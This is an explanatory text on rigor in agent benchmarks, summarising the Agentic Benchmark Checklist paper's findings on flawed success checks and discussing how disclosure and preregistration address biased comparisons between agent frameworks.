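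*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is used to assess benchmarks themselves. The checklist covers whether an agent needs the intended ability to solve each task, whether a pass means the agent succeeded, and whether the benchmark's builders report its limitations. The researchers found that τ-bench accepted empty replies as successes on some tasks and that SWE-bench Verified had too few tests to catch some wrong fixes. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. The checklist would most benefit teams that build their own benchmarks, as the AgentForge team did. AgentForge's automatic checks tested the output's format and whether it had content, so an inaccurate summary could pass.

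Disclosure works best against biases that leave a record, such as an old version of a rival, a generous retry rule or a discarded run. It helps much less when the bias comes from work that nobody did. Suppose the team in the invented comparison reveals that it tried 15 versions of the three-agent framework's prompts and one version of the single agent's. Readers now know that the five-task lead may come from tuning, but they can't work out from the published logs how many tasks the single agent would have solved after 15 versions. To find out, someone has to write those versions, choose among them on practice tasks and run both systems again on tasks that neither team has seen. Readers also won't learn about frameworks that lost to their baselines and never became papers, unless teams register their comparisons before they know who won.
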